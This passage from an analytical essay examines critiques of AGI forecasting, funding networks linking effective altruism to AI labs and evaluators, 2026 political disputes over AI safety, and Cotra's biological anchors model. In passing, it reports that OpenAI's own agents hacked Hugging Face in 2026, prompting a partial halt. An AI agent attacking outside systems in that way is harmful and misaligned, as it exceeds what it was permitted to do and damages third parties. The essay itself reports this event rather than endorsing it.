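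This recommendation about testing does not depend on what Gebru and Torres say about Huxley or the history of eugenics. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a position paper, reaches much the same conclusion by asking what makes a research goal scientifically useful. It, too, calls for specific goals, along with several approaches to them and a wider range of people choosing them.

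The recommendation also doesn't include a forecast of when AGI will arrive. People can build things they cannot properly test, so AGI might be a bad goal and still arrive in 2030.

### Doom and salvation

In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres had already accused rationalists of creating a "secular religion". The 2024 paper compares beliefs about AGI with eschatology, the part of theology about the end of the world. According to these beliefs, AGI will cure ageing and spread humanity among the stars if it shares human values, and the default outcome is doom if it doesn't. On this view, a few clever people stand between humanity and disaster, which Gebru thinks flatters them. She said the belief also suits billionaires, because it means they should save the species and not worry about how they treat their workers.

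Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, make a similar argument in *The AI Con* (2025). They group people who promise paradise with people who predict extinction, because they think both distract from the harm AI is doing now. A Scroll.in review describes the two groups as sharing a "religious-like faith" in technology.

Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in physics, focuses on what believers hope for. His book *More Everything Forever* (2025) begins with Yudkowsky. Farrell (2025) notes in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* that Yudkowsky's hopes for humanity include perfect health and immortality. Such hopes could distort a forecast, because someone who longs to escape death has a motive to believe that AGI will arrive in their lifetime.

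The resemblance to religion proves little by itself, because many warnings about nuclear war and climate change also describe a catastrophe that people can avert if enough of them act in time. It is more useful to compare how religious groups and forecasters respond when their predictions fail. Some religious groups have moved the date of a failed prophecy and remained just as confident. A forecaster whose prediction fails should change the method as well as the date, or become less confident, and outsiders can check whether that happened.

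### What the critics say about dates

Gebru and Torres point out that earlier attempts to build AGI mostly failed, but their argument is about why people want it, and they offer no timeline of their own. Gebru's institute, DAIR, is more direct. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, its web page about the paper, mocks chief executives for saying that AGI will come "any day now".

Bender and Hanna reject the question of when AGI will arrive. In Next Big Idea Club's *Beyond the Hype*, a summary of their book, they call AGI poorly defined and point out that p(doom) depends on the concept. On their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, they treated a forecast that superintelligence could arrive within two years as a way of making AGI seem inevitable. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly complains that the promise of imminent AGI is "tilting the scales" in other debates about AI.

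This is a good reply to anyone who says AGI is certain, but a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 thinks it is equally likely not to have arrived by then. The complaint about definitions is more damaging, though forecasters can answer it by specifying a test for AGI.

Becker predicts that AGI is "at best a long, long way off", according to Grossman's (2025) review of his book, *More Everything Forever*. He argues that exponential trends end, that resources are limited and that scientists understand little about how the brain works. His prediction is hard to score, because if AGI arrived in 2045, he and his critics could still disagree about whether he had been wrong.

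### A bundle of people who disagree

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh answered the TESCREAL argument in a 2023 article, "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", before the *First Monday* paper appeared. They objected that the argument puts groups that disagree with each other under one acronym and treats them as guilty by association. Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, is a left-wing transhumanist. On Bungacast's podcast *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025), he and Sennesh discussed what an alternative to "bourgeois futurism" might look like. Someone can share Huxley's interest in enhancing people without sharing the politics of Musk or the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

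*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan's 2024 essay in Asterisk, was more generous about the label. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that AI will do much to shape it. An outsider may see assumptions that people in Silicon Valley no longer notice, just as a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats, who seem to disagree about everything, both believe in elections.

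Brennan objects that Torres infers a single creed from these shared assumptions. Many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in transhumanism. Torres also quotes the community's thought experiments as if they were plans. Yudkowsky once argued that torturing one person for fifty years would be better than an unimaginably large number of people each getting a speck of dust in the eye. Nobody will ever face that choice, and Brennan points out that academic ethics is full of equally repugnant puzzles.

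Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Bender and Hanna, in a passage that Eye quotes, say that people concerned about humanity's future should work as hard as possible to cut carbon emissions. That follows only if climate change is a greater danger than AI. Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at about one in a thousand, and most longtermists put the risk from AI much higher. Brennan thinks anyone who expected AI to threaten extinction within thirty years would worry about it, whatever their philosophy.

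That is true for large probabilities. A 1% chance of losing everyone now alive is an expected loss of about 80 million lives, which should alarm even people who care nothing for future generations. At one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, and many other causes would come first for them. A longtermist who counts trillions of future people might still put AI at the top. So philosophy matters more as the probability falls, and Brennan goes too far in saying it "doesn't really enter into it".

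### When a belief's origin matters

A clock that has stopped at three o'clock shows three whatever the time is, so it gives you no evidence of the time. But concluding that it isn't three because the clock has stopped would be the genetic fallacy.

The same reasoning applies to people, though few of them are as unresponsive as a stopped clock. How much a forecaster's word is worth depends on how much likelier they are to say something if it is true than if it is false. In the odds form of Bayes' rule,

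new odds = old odds × P(they say it, if true) / P(they say it, if false).

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, which is odds of 1 to 4. You then hear a forecaster say that it will arrive by then. The numbers here are invented:

| What you learn | Chance if AGI is coming by 2036 | Chance if it is not | Your new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful forecaster predicts it | 60% | 20% | 43% |
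| A forecaster with a strong bias predicts it | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| A forecaster who would say so regardless predicts it | 90% | 90% | 20% |

Showing that ideology produced a forecast moves you down the table, but it can only take you back to the 20% you started with. A lower estimate would require a forecaster who was more likely to predict AGI when it was not coming than when it was, or separate evidence that AGI is far away.

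Evidence that you can check for yourself counts whatever the motives of the person who published it. If an experimental result is twice as likely when AGI is coming by 2036 as when it isn't, it raises a 20% probability of AGI by then to 33%, even if the person who published it hopes to live forever. Still, a believer may publish only the results that fit, so you also need to know what they left out.

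Josh Marshall, founder of the political news site Talking Points Memo, drew this distinction in a September 2026 column, writing that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine." ERL is his abbreviation for effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism, and he found the popular versions of all three a mixture of absurd and nonsensical ideas. He wrote that he lacked the qualifications to settle questions about the dangers of AI and so, like most readers, depended on what other people told him. It gave him "a lot of pause" that so many of the people raising the alarm came from those movements.

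In a companion column, Talking Points Memo also noted that these movements are everywhere, both among the people building advanced AI and among those warning about it. So when an AI company and its fiercest critic give the same short timeline, they may not have reached it independently.

### IQ and the year 2029

Jaiswal reports Gebru and Torres's claim that the community's "obsession with IQ" goes back to the first eugenicists. Even if they are right, a critic can't use this history alone to reject the idea that intelligence can be measured. Galton argued in 1869 that talent was inherited, decades before anyone had a usable intelligence test, and he would probably have believed it whatever the tests showed, so his opinion deserves no weight. But anyone can repeat the tests behind *g*, the general factor that Alexander cited against Pinker. Galton also developed the statistical idea of correlation,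 and researchers who study bias in software can use it without endorsing his other beliefs.

His history matters more to questions about values. No measurement can establish which human traits count as improvements, and eugenicists did terrible harm when they claimed to know. That is a good reason to ask who would decide what an aligned AGI should want, but it is not evidence about when AGI will arrive.

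The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicts that AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, a claim Becker criticises in the chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). Kurzweil also expects people to merge with AI and multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045, and he hopes to live long enough to benefit, so he has a strong motive for expecting AGI soon. He has kept to 2029 since the 1990s, through slow and fast periods in AI research. That may be good judgement, but it may also mean that he would have said 2029 in any case, so his confidence alone should not persuade anyone.

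A 2012 study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, both from the community, provides some evidence on whether such hopes distort forecasts in general. They examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found no sign that forecasters tended to place it just before the end of their own lives. However, more than a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years ahead, even though they were made in different decades. If people in both 1970 and 2010 say "about twenty years", that estimate is little help in judging when AI will come.

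Kurzweil's argument from the growth of computing power has to be judged separately, because anyone can look up the figures. Becker's reply that exponential trends end is the right kind of objection, and it defeats the claim that a singularity is inevitable, but it doesn't show that the trend will end too soon for AGI. Suppose AGI needed 32 times as much computing power as today's models use, and the available power doubled every two years. Five doublings would take ten years, so a trend that ended after fifteen would have lasted long enough. Becker would have to show that the trend will end too early, or that AGI needs something more than computing power.

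The same test applies to Bengio, whose warnings carry weight because he worked on AI long before he became alarmed about it. Gebru said that he became a doomer "all of a sudden" after talking to Max Tegmark, the head of the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. If so, his view is less independent of the community than it looks. But Torres remembers that, years earlier, longtermists had struggled to interest Hinton and Bengio in superintelligence. The arguments had been around for a long time, and the main change was in the AI systems. That fits Bengio's own explanation that language models changed his mind.

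### Applying the test to the critics

The critics have histories and motives of their own. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, an EA Forum post, traces Gebru and Torres's talk of false paradises to theological and political arguments from the first half of the twentieth century. Brennan quotes Torres as writing that, if technology keeps developing at its current rate, a global catastrophe is almost certainly a matter of time, and that people should slow innovation or halt it completely. This prediction of disaster, with a way to avoid it, resembles the story Torres calls a religion, but the resemblance doesn't refute either Torres or Yudkowsky.

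Brennan makes a similar mistake by concluding that Torres's critique "ultimately comes from" a complete rejection of technological progress. That might explain why Torres dislikes the community, but it doesn't show whether Torres is right that longtermism can excuse harm to people alive today.

The critics are not fully independent either. Hanna works at Gebru's institute, and Gebru and Bender co-wrote a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models. "The TESCREAL bundle" appeared in the special issue of *First Monday* whose contributors reviewed one another's work. Agreement among these critics should count for less than agreement among strangers, and the same applies to forecasters who share an office in Berkeley.

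A hostile review on Substack, *“The AI Con” Con*, argues that Bender and Hanna's description of AI would have been fair in 2020 but has hardly changed since, and adds that they admit to not using the technology. People who refuse to use a tool may go on calling it useless however much it improves, so their opinion is weak evidence of what it can do. Their book also went to press in late 2024, before much of the recent progress. But they also write about the electricity that data centres consume and the conditions of the workers who filter training data, and anyone can check those claims without using a chatbot.

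## The charge that money and personal networks spread the ideas

Critics say belief in near-term AGI spread largely through money and personal connections. A few technology billionaires have funded the community's institutes, AI advisers in government offices and the early years of companies that now want to build AGI. Some of the people involved have shared houses or married each other. Most of this is public, often because the donors published it, and the dispute is about what it proves.

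### The founding of the AI companies

DeepMind, which started in London in 2010, met its first big investor through Yudkowsky's institute. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Yudkowsky had introduced two of the founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to Peter Thiel, who then invested £1.4 million. Thiel was also a large donor to the institute. Another early investor was Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype and has given heavily to work on AI risk. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

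OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, which Elon Musk helped create as a guard against the dangers of AI, according to The Standard. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. Under the arrangement, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and oversaw its safety and governance work with another director. Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, noted that OpenAI was then working mostly on advancing the state of the art. So a donor worried about AI was giving OpenAI general support as it built AI, in the hope of influencing how it did so.

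Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, whom he later married. Open Philanthropy disclosed the shared house and the engagement when it announced the grant.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI could not have needed Open Philanthropy's grant much and was really getting an endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2017), MIRI received a three-year grant of $3.75 million that October, an eighth as much as OpenAI.

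Hoffman probably underrated the money. OpenAI said in 2024 that as a non-profit it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, so Open Philanthropy's grant made up roughly a fifth of the total. But the grant came more than a year after OpenAI opened, so it cannot explain why OpenAI exists. A commenter in the EA Forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* called it a misunderstanding to think that OpenAI might never have existed without the grant. The same discussion includes a recollection that Altman had offered the board seat casually, with "no worries if not".

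The seat on OpenAI's board gave the community less control than either side might have expected. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Toner, who had worked for Open Philanthropy, joined that year, and in November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman. Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

The financial link is strongest at Anthropic, which the Amodeis and at least nine colleagues left OpenAI to found. Anthropic (2021) announced a first investment round of $124 million that May. Tallinn led the round, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021), and Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt took part. The EA Forum puts the second round at $580 million. Anthropic said Bankman-Fried led it and named two of his senior colleagues among the other investors. His companies put in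 about $500 million, and after they went bankrupt their administrators sold the stake for about $1.3 billion.

People with close ties to effective altruism therefore led both rounds, worth $704 million in total. They bought shares, so they stood to profit if Anthropic built and sold something powerful. Tallinn and Moskovitz have funded both warnings about advanced AI and a company that builds it. Larger investors with no such ties came later, and in 2023 Amazon and Google promised Anthropic up to $6 billion.

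Anthropic's leaders distance themselves from the movement. Curi and Caputo quote Daniela Amodei saying in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology," and her brother also says he is not a member. A founder can accept a movement's money without joining it, but the movement's money still helped start Anthropic.

### Fellows, think tanks and newsrooms

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI advisers inside the American government. It had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, who went to work in Congress and at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Their hosts got free staff who knew something about AI. A legislator who knows little about AI will tend to start from whatever the adviser considers urgent, so the arrangement matters even if nobody gives the fellows orders.

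In December Politico described a similar arrangement on the industry's side. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

Some effective altruists had openly recommended government work. Jason Matheny, who had been running a research agency for the American intelligence services, told an effective altruist audience in 2017 that even "fairly junior positions" could carry great influence. He later worked in the Biden White House and then headed RAND, a think tank. Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and had helped to shape Biden's executive order on AI. This is a clear case of people with money and connections affecting policy, though it does not show that the policy was wrong or that officials would have written a very different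 one without RAND.

Donors also pay for journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has taken money from Open Philanthropy, supports early-career reporters in established newsrooms. A headline collected in the Washington Examiner's *Effective altruism* accuses technology donors of funding a fellowship that shapes coverage of "their pet issue". The New York Post went much further in *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists embedded* (2026), which circulated on a blog in May. It accused Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, of asking readers to donate to "the cult". "Embedded" implies that somebody placed him at the paper, but Klein was a well-known journalist before effective altruists had money to spend on newsrooms. The figure of 80 combines people who may have received a salary with people who may simply agree with the movement.

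The money has also reached the right. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traces Humans First, a campaign about AI with a following among Trump's supporters, to a project of the Center for AI Safety, with early funding from Open Philanthropy.

### Who pays to measure AI

The bodies that measure and forecast AI progress depend on some of the same donors, though not all to the same degree.

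METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, though the companies have given it free access and computing credits. In 2024 it raised about $17 million, its largest publicly known gift, through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists that works with the TED conferences. METR's personal links to the community are closer than its financial ones. The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, notes that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, founded an effective altruism society at Exeter in 2015, and that METR began inside Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center.

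The Stanford Review also says that Coefficient Giving provides most of the Forecasting Research Institute's funding. Epoch AI has relied heavily on the same donor. AI Impacts, which runs the best-known survey of AI researchers, started as a project at MIRI and has received money from Open Philanthropy and from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of Tallinn's main channels for giving.

Donors cannot change a model's test results, and outsiders can repeat many of the tests. A donor paying for early AGI dates would also not have wanted two of the published forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute published dates from its superforecasters that were much later than those of most of the community. The semi-informative priors report, which Open Philanthropy itself published, gave a lower probability of AGI by 2036 than Karnofsky did.

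Donors have more influence over which questions researchers ask. Suppose twenty equally good teams want to study AI progress. Ten have found reasons to expect it to be fast, and ten to expect it to be slow. A worried donor funds eight teams from the first group and two from the second. All ten funded teams do honest work, but four times as many reports point to fast progress as to slow. Readers could correct for this if they knew how many proposals of each kind the donor had turned down, but donors rarely publish that.

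A donor's priorities can also affect the choice of tests. METR needs tasks that a computer or an expert can mark, and many of them involve software. A foundation that fears AI will automate AI development has good reason to fund software tasks, but a high score on them is weaker evidence of how well AI could do nursing or run a restaurant than of how well it could write software. METR describes its tasks in detail, so readers can check what they cover.

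Money from the companies creates its own problems. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI built to test AI models, and had access to many of the problems and answers. Epoch disclosed the funding in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a striking score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying, and Epoch admitted that it should have been more open. OpenAI said it had not trained on the problems, but outsiders could not easily check, which is a practical problem with concealed interests even when nobody has cheated.

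### Slowing AI down or speeding it up

Critics accuse the community of holding AI back by spreading fear, and also of having sped it up. Someone can believe both, since the investments date mainly from 2010 to 2022 and the loudest calls for restraint came later. But the two charges need different evidence, and anyone who wants AI to arrive quickly should welcome the speedup to whatever extent it happened.

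Altman made the boldest case that the community sped AI up. In a 2023 post, he wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind find funding, had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI and had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Altman may have enjoyed saying this, since Yudkowsky wanted to shut OpenAI down. Investment records support part of his claim. Donors and investors who took AGI seriously gave money to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic when few others shared their ambition, and Anthropic's arrival gave OpenAI a strong competitor. Christiano's work on learning from human feedback, which he did for safety, helped turn language models into products that people would pay for.

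It is harder to say how much difference all this made. Google already had a large AI laboratory of its own, and the chips and data that language models needed would have existed anyway. The EA Forum commenter's argument that OpenAI didn't depend on Open Philanthropy applies only to one grant, not to Altman's claim about ideas, which would hold even if the community had never given OpenAI any money.

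The best evidence for the charge of slowing AI is the spread of concern inside the companies, where more than a thousand employees signed a letter about pacing AI in July 2026. Nadav Brandes, the geneticist once put off by the movement's interest in AI, told AFP in Khaleej Times that without its pioneers "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously". He meant this as praise, but a critic could use it as an accusation. His claim is probably overstated, since Hinton and Bengio say that language models changed their minds.

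Evidence that the community has slowed the technology itself is weaker. OpenAI partly halted work on its models in the summer of 2026, but that was after its own agents had hacked Hugging Face. The hack would have given it reason to stop even if nobody had written about superintelligence.

These influences also make the forecasts harder to judge. Persuading investors that AGI is possible may bring it closer, while persuading governments that it is near may delay it. If AGI doesn't arrive by the predicted date because countries agreed to slow down, the forecaster may still have been right about the technology. If it arrives on time because the forecast attracted the money, the forecast was partly self-fulfilling. Forecasts are easier to judge when forecasters state what they assume about investment and regulation.

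### The autumn of 2026

The political fight grew out of the Hugging Face attack in July. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies released an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz printed it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* when it had 1,224 signatures. The signatories wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

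OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. An early count found 546 signatures from Anthropic (9.8% of employees), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google and its DeepMind laboratory (1.9%), with the percentages based on staff numbers on LinkedIn. Some of the most senior staff had signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

A 27-year-old researcher called Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, on 8 September according to the blogger DataRepublican. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, and more than 100 million people viewed his post. The Free Press Journal reported that Bilal Chughtai had since resigned from DeepMind's safety team because he feared humanity was running out of time, and that his colleague Josh Engels had left for METR.

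Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis broadly agreed with him. Two days later Trump spoke to a technology conference in Los Angeles by calling the phone of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and said, "The whole thing is a hoax." He also suggested online that the people warning about AI were working for someone in secret, and Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) quotes his promise that "soon you'll find out" who it was.

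The Defense Department's post, "Americanism, not effective altruism", appeared within the same few days. On 15 September Emil Michael, a senior official there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". Singer believes this was the first public claim that effective altruism lay behind Amodei's appeal. Scribner reported that David Sacks, a Trump adviser and venture capitalist, dismissed the groups seeking tougher rules as a "Doomer Industrial Complex". By 17 September Gold (2026) had described, in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, an administration effort to portray effective altruists as the enemy.

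That week Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, made the longest argument against the movement in an essay for The Free Press, an American news site. He argued that effective altruists were trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans, and cited Bankman-Fried as a warning that talk of saving humanity can hide self-interest. On X he compared the movement to Marxism-Leninism. In posts that Yáñez-Richards quotes, he wrote that both rely on a small enlightened group with special knowledge of the future, which must restrict everyone else for their own good.

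Sankar's comparison raises a fair question about who should decide, but the letter's signatories had asked an elected government to act. If nobody acts, a few people at AI companies, also unelected, will keep deciding how fast to build.

The White House memo surfaced in the week of 21 September. Its author accused the movement of ranking "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and grouped the Amodeis' family and professional ties under the heading "The Anthropic knot". He also listed abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without directly connecting them to Amodei. Little of this bears on whether AI is dangerous. According to Curi and Caputo, attacks also came from outside the right, and a Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company called the movement's beliefs crazy and dangerous.

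### Documented ties and inferred plans

The Stanford Review went furthest in arguing that the summer's events were coordinated. It claimed to have found evidence of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to use the Hugging Face attack, the letter and Coxon's resignation to win public support for a slowdown.

Its best evidence concerns Coxon. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his post. Within 15 minutes of the post, three accounts had shared it, including those of Kokotajlo and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI. Coxon's account was less than a week old and had no followers. He had evidently arranged his announcement with the newspaper, and someone had probably told a few sympathisers to expect it. People who leave a company in protest often make such arrangements, and these do not show that the same people planned Amodei's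 essay or the letter six weeks earlier.

The letter did have organisers, who acknowledged their role. Encode AI and another non-profit, Guidelight AI Standards, openly supported it. The Stanford Review connected both groups to effective altruism through old forum accounts, past jobs, political donations and shared funders. Elsewhere, the article drew connections through marriages and former romantic partners.

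With so many kinds of link, an investigator is likely to find one. Suppose there are five kinds, and any given person in AI safety has a 30% chance of each, independently of the others. The chance that a person has at least one is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

If 83% of people in the field had a tie to the community, the chance that six picked at random would all have one would be 0.83⁶, or about a third. These numbers are invented, but the community has funded much of the field, so such ties are to be expected whether or not anyone has a plan. They are almost equally likely in both cases, which makes them very weak evidence of a plan.

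The critics can be linked in the same way. Thiel co-founded the Stanford Review, which Sacks once edited, and Palantir, where Sankar works. The Review, Sacks and Sankar all attacked effective altruism within weeks of each other. These links don't show that Thiel arranged the attacks, and he was an early patron of Yudkowsky and DeepMind.

The Stanford Review also made mistakes that favour its story. It described the letter as a call for the government to slow AI development, when the signatories had asked only for the means to do so. It said Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, which he helped to found but Max Tegmark heads. And it treated two bills introduced in Congress on 23 July, two days after it says the attack became public, as part of the sequence, though one was an amended version of an existing bill. (The sponsors of both had taken donations from Anthropic, which is a documented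 tie and worth knowing.)

DataRepublican inferred a plan from the movement's philosophy. She argued that anyone who multiplies a non-zero chance by the loss of humanity must want to stop AI "by any means necessary". Yet many effective altruists work at companies that build advanced AI, and the movement's members disagree about whether to stop building it. Proving a plan requires messages, a shared schedule or payments for particular acts, and neither she nor the Stanford Review produced any of these.

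### The replies

The philosopher Peter Singer answered the charge about shrimp with figures on people in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026). He wrote that donors had directed $1.4 billion to charities assessed by GiveWell, which should save more than 340,000 lives. His newspaper column gave $2.6 billion for the same number of lives. He contrasted this giving with the administration's cuts to foreign aid. This is a strong reply to anyone who says the movement does not care about people now alive, but these figures do not show whether its spending on AI has distorted the debate.

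Singer also cited a 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists, in which 61% would have put the movement's resources into reducing present suffering and 35% preferred long-term causes, which then included AI safety. He has often complained that some members pay too much attention to extinction, and he says he is not a doomer. But he thinks the movement was right to warn years ago that AI might not do what people wanted. He suspects that the administration singled out Anthropic partly because the company refused in February to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement.

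Robinson, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, was more conciliatory. He told AFP in November that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misread them, and that it could explain them better. He saw the attention as a chance to open up, and said the movement was growing again after several bad years following FTX's collapse. His organisation supports effective altruism without directing it, which makes a single plan less plausible, but donors can still greatly influence a leaderless movement. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, said in the same report that the movement was now large enough that "it's actually really influencing the world".

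The attacks may not have worked. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and they report that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began. Singer emphasized similar polls. These polls show that the concern is common well beyond a circle of donors, but the people who answer them are no better able than the forecasters to predict when AGI will arrive.

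### Money on the other side

The largest estimate of the movement's spending is $5.9 billion over six years, or about $1 billion a year. It comes from the Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, and the Washington Examiner repeated it. The total includes left-of-centre political causes and general grant-making. Coefficient Giving, the biggest donor, put $205 million into work on transformative AI over nearly two years, so its AI grants can account for only a modest part of the total.

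Technology companies and investors have spent heavily to prevent the rules that safety groups want. Leading the Future, a political fund, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund opposes having AI laws that differ from state to state and supports candidates who favour lighter regulation. Meta set up separate funds for state elections. It also spent about $24 million lobbying the federal government in 2024, though only part of that concerned AI.

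The industry is divided, however. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI rules. That was about a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised by then, and Anthropic would itself have to follow those rules. Critics reply that strict rules can protect a rich company from smaller rivals.

Sums like these are an imperfect guide to influence. In the spring of 2026, a White House team spent months negotiating an executive order that would have put AI models through an extended government review. Mint reported that Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap it in a last-minute call in May, which surprised and annoyed the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff.

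## How AI timelines are calculated

Knowing who paid for a forecast, or who repeated it, does not tell anyone whether the arithmetic behind it is sound. Most calculated timelines rely on the same simple sum. The forecaster picks a quantity that grows as AI improves, decides how much of it AGI or transformative AI would need, and works out when the trend will get there. If the quantity doubles at a steady rate,

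time to arrival = doubling time × log₂(amount needed / amount today).

Forecasters can calculate a timeline by estimating when a quantity that has been doubling will reach the amount needed for a particular kind of AI system. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report used computing power as the quantity, while METR uses the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. Forecasters can measure today's amount and, with more difficulty, the past doubling time. They have to estimate the amount needed, because no such system exists yet, and they are also making a judgement if they assume that the doubling will continue.

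### Biological anchors

*Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) runs to more than 200 pages. Cotra, who was a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked readers not to share the main graphs widely because the draft might contain errors and did not represent the foundation's official view. The report still became the best-known timeline of the early 2020s.

She measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. To estimate how many a transformative system would take, she used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. One was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. Another was the computation performed by all the animal brains in evolutionary history, for which she counted only nematode worms because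 other animals added very little to the total. For the anchors between these two, she imagined an AI that ran about as much computation as a brain, and estimated how much training it would need if it had to plan over seconds, weeks or years.

These comparisons gave wildly different answers, so Cotra weighted them by how plausible she found each one. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that she spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. She then projected when somebody could afford the computation, using trends in the price of hardware, in what companies would spend on training, and in how efficiently their algorithms used each operation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. (Karnofsky's summary put the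 50% mark at 2055.)

By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to 2040. In a post-mortem on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, Alexander compared her inputs with what had happened since:

| Input | How Cotra chose it | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Computation needed | Comparisons with biology, weighted by judgement | Still unknown |
| Hardware prices and spending | Past trends and judgement | Close to her figures |
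| Length of training runs | Left out | Grew, adding to the total |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Mostly one paper on image recognition, adjusted by judgement | Improved about 3 times a year, against her 1.3 |

Most of the forecast's error came from the last row. The paper had found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program halved about every 16 months, so efficiency improved about 1.7 times a year. Cotra suspected that progress towards a transformative system would be slower than on such a narrow problem, and she adjusted the figure down. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 program had become an easy task.

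A simplified sum shows how much the mistake mattered. Suppose a transformative system needs 10³³ FLOP, or ten billion times as much as GPT-3. With both kinds of progress combined, Cotra expected the effective amount of computation to grow about 3.6 times a year. Starting from 2020, growth at that rate would take

10 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 18 years,

which gives 2038. The actual rate was about 10.7 times a year, which would take under ten years and gives 2030. Cotra's model was more complicated than this, but it responded in a similar way. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended it to include AI speeding up its own research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's newer figures into Davidson's version in 2025, the date became 2030.

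Alexander found this encouraging, because correcting one or two numbers in 2020 would have produced a date like the ones many forecasters now give. But AGI has not arrived and those forecasters may all be wrong, so agreeing with them is not evidence that the date is right. Events have so far tested Cotra's growth rates but not her anchors. Alexander also reports that her result barely changes if one drops every anchor except the brain-sized AI that plans over hours or days. This means including the worms didn't distort the date, but the brain may still be a poor guide.

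Her stated uncertainty was also too small. She gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought this was because she had treated inputs such as algorithmic efficiency as single numbers rather than ranges.

### Whether the brain is a guide

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). It is a series of imaginary conversations, the first with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in 1988 had projected human-level AI for about 2010. Moravec had estimated the brain's computing power and extended the trend in hardware until machines caught up. By 2010 the largest supercomputers had passed his estimate, but nobody had built human-level AI.

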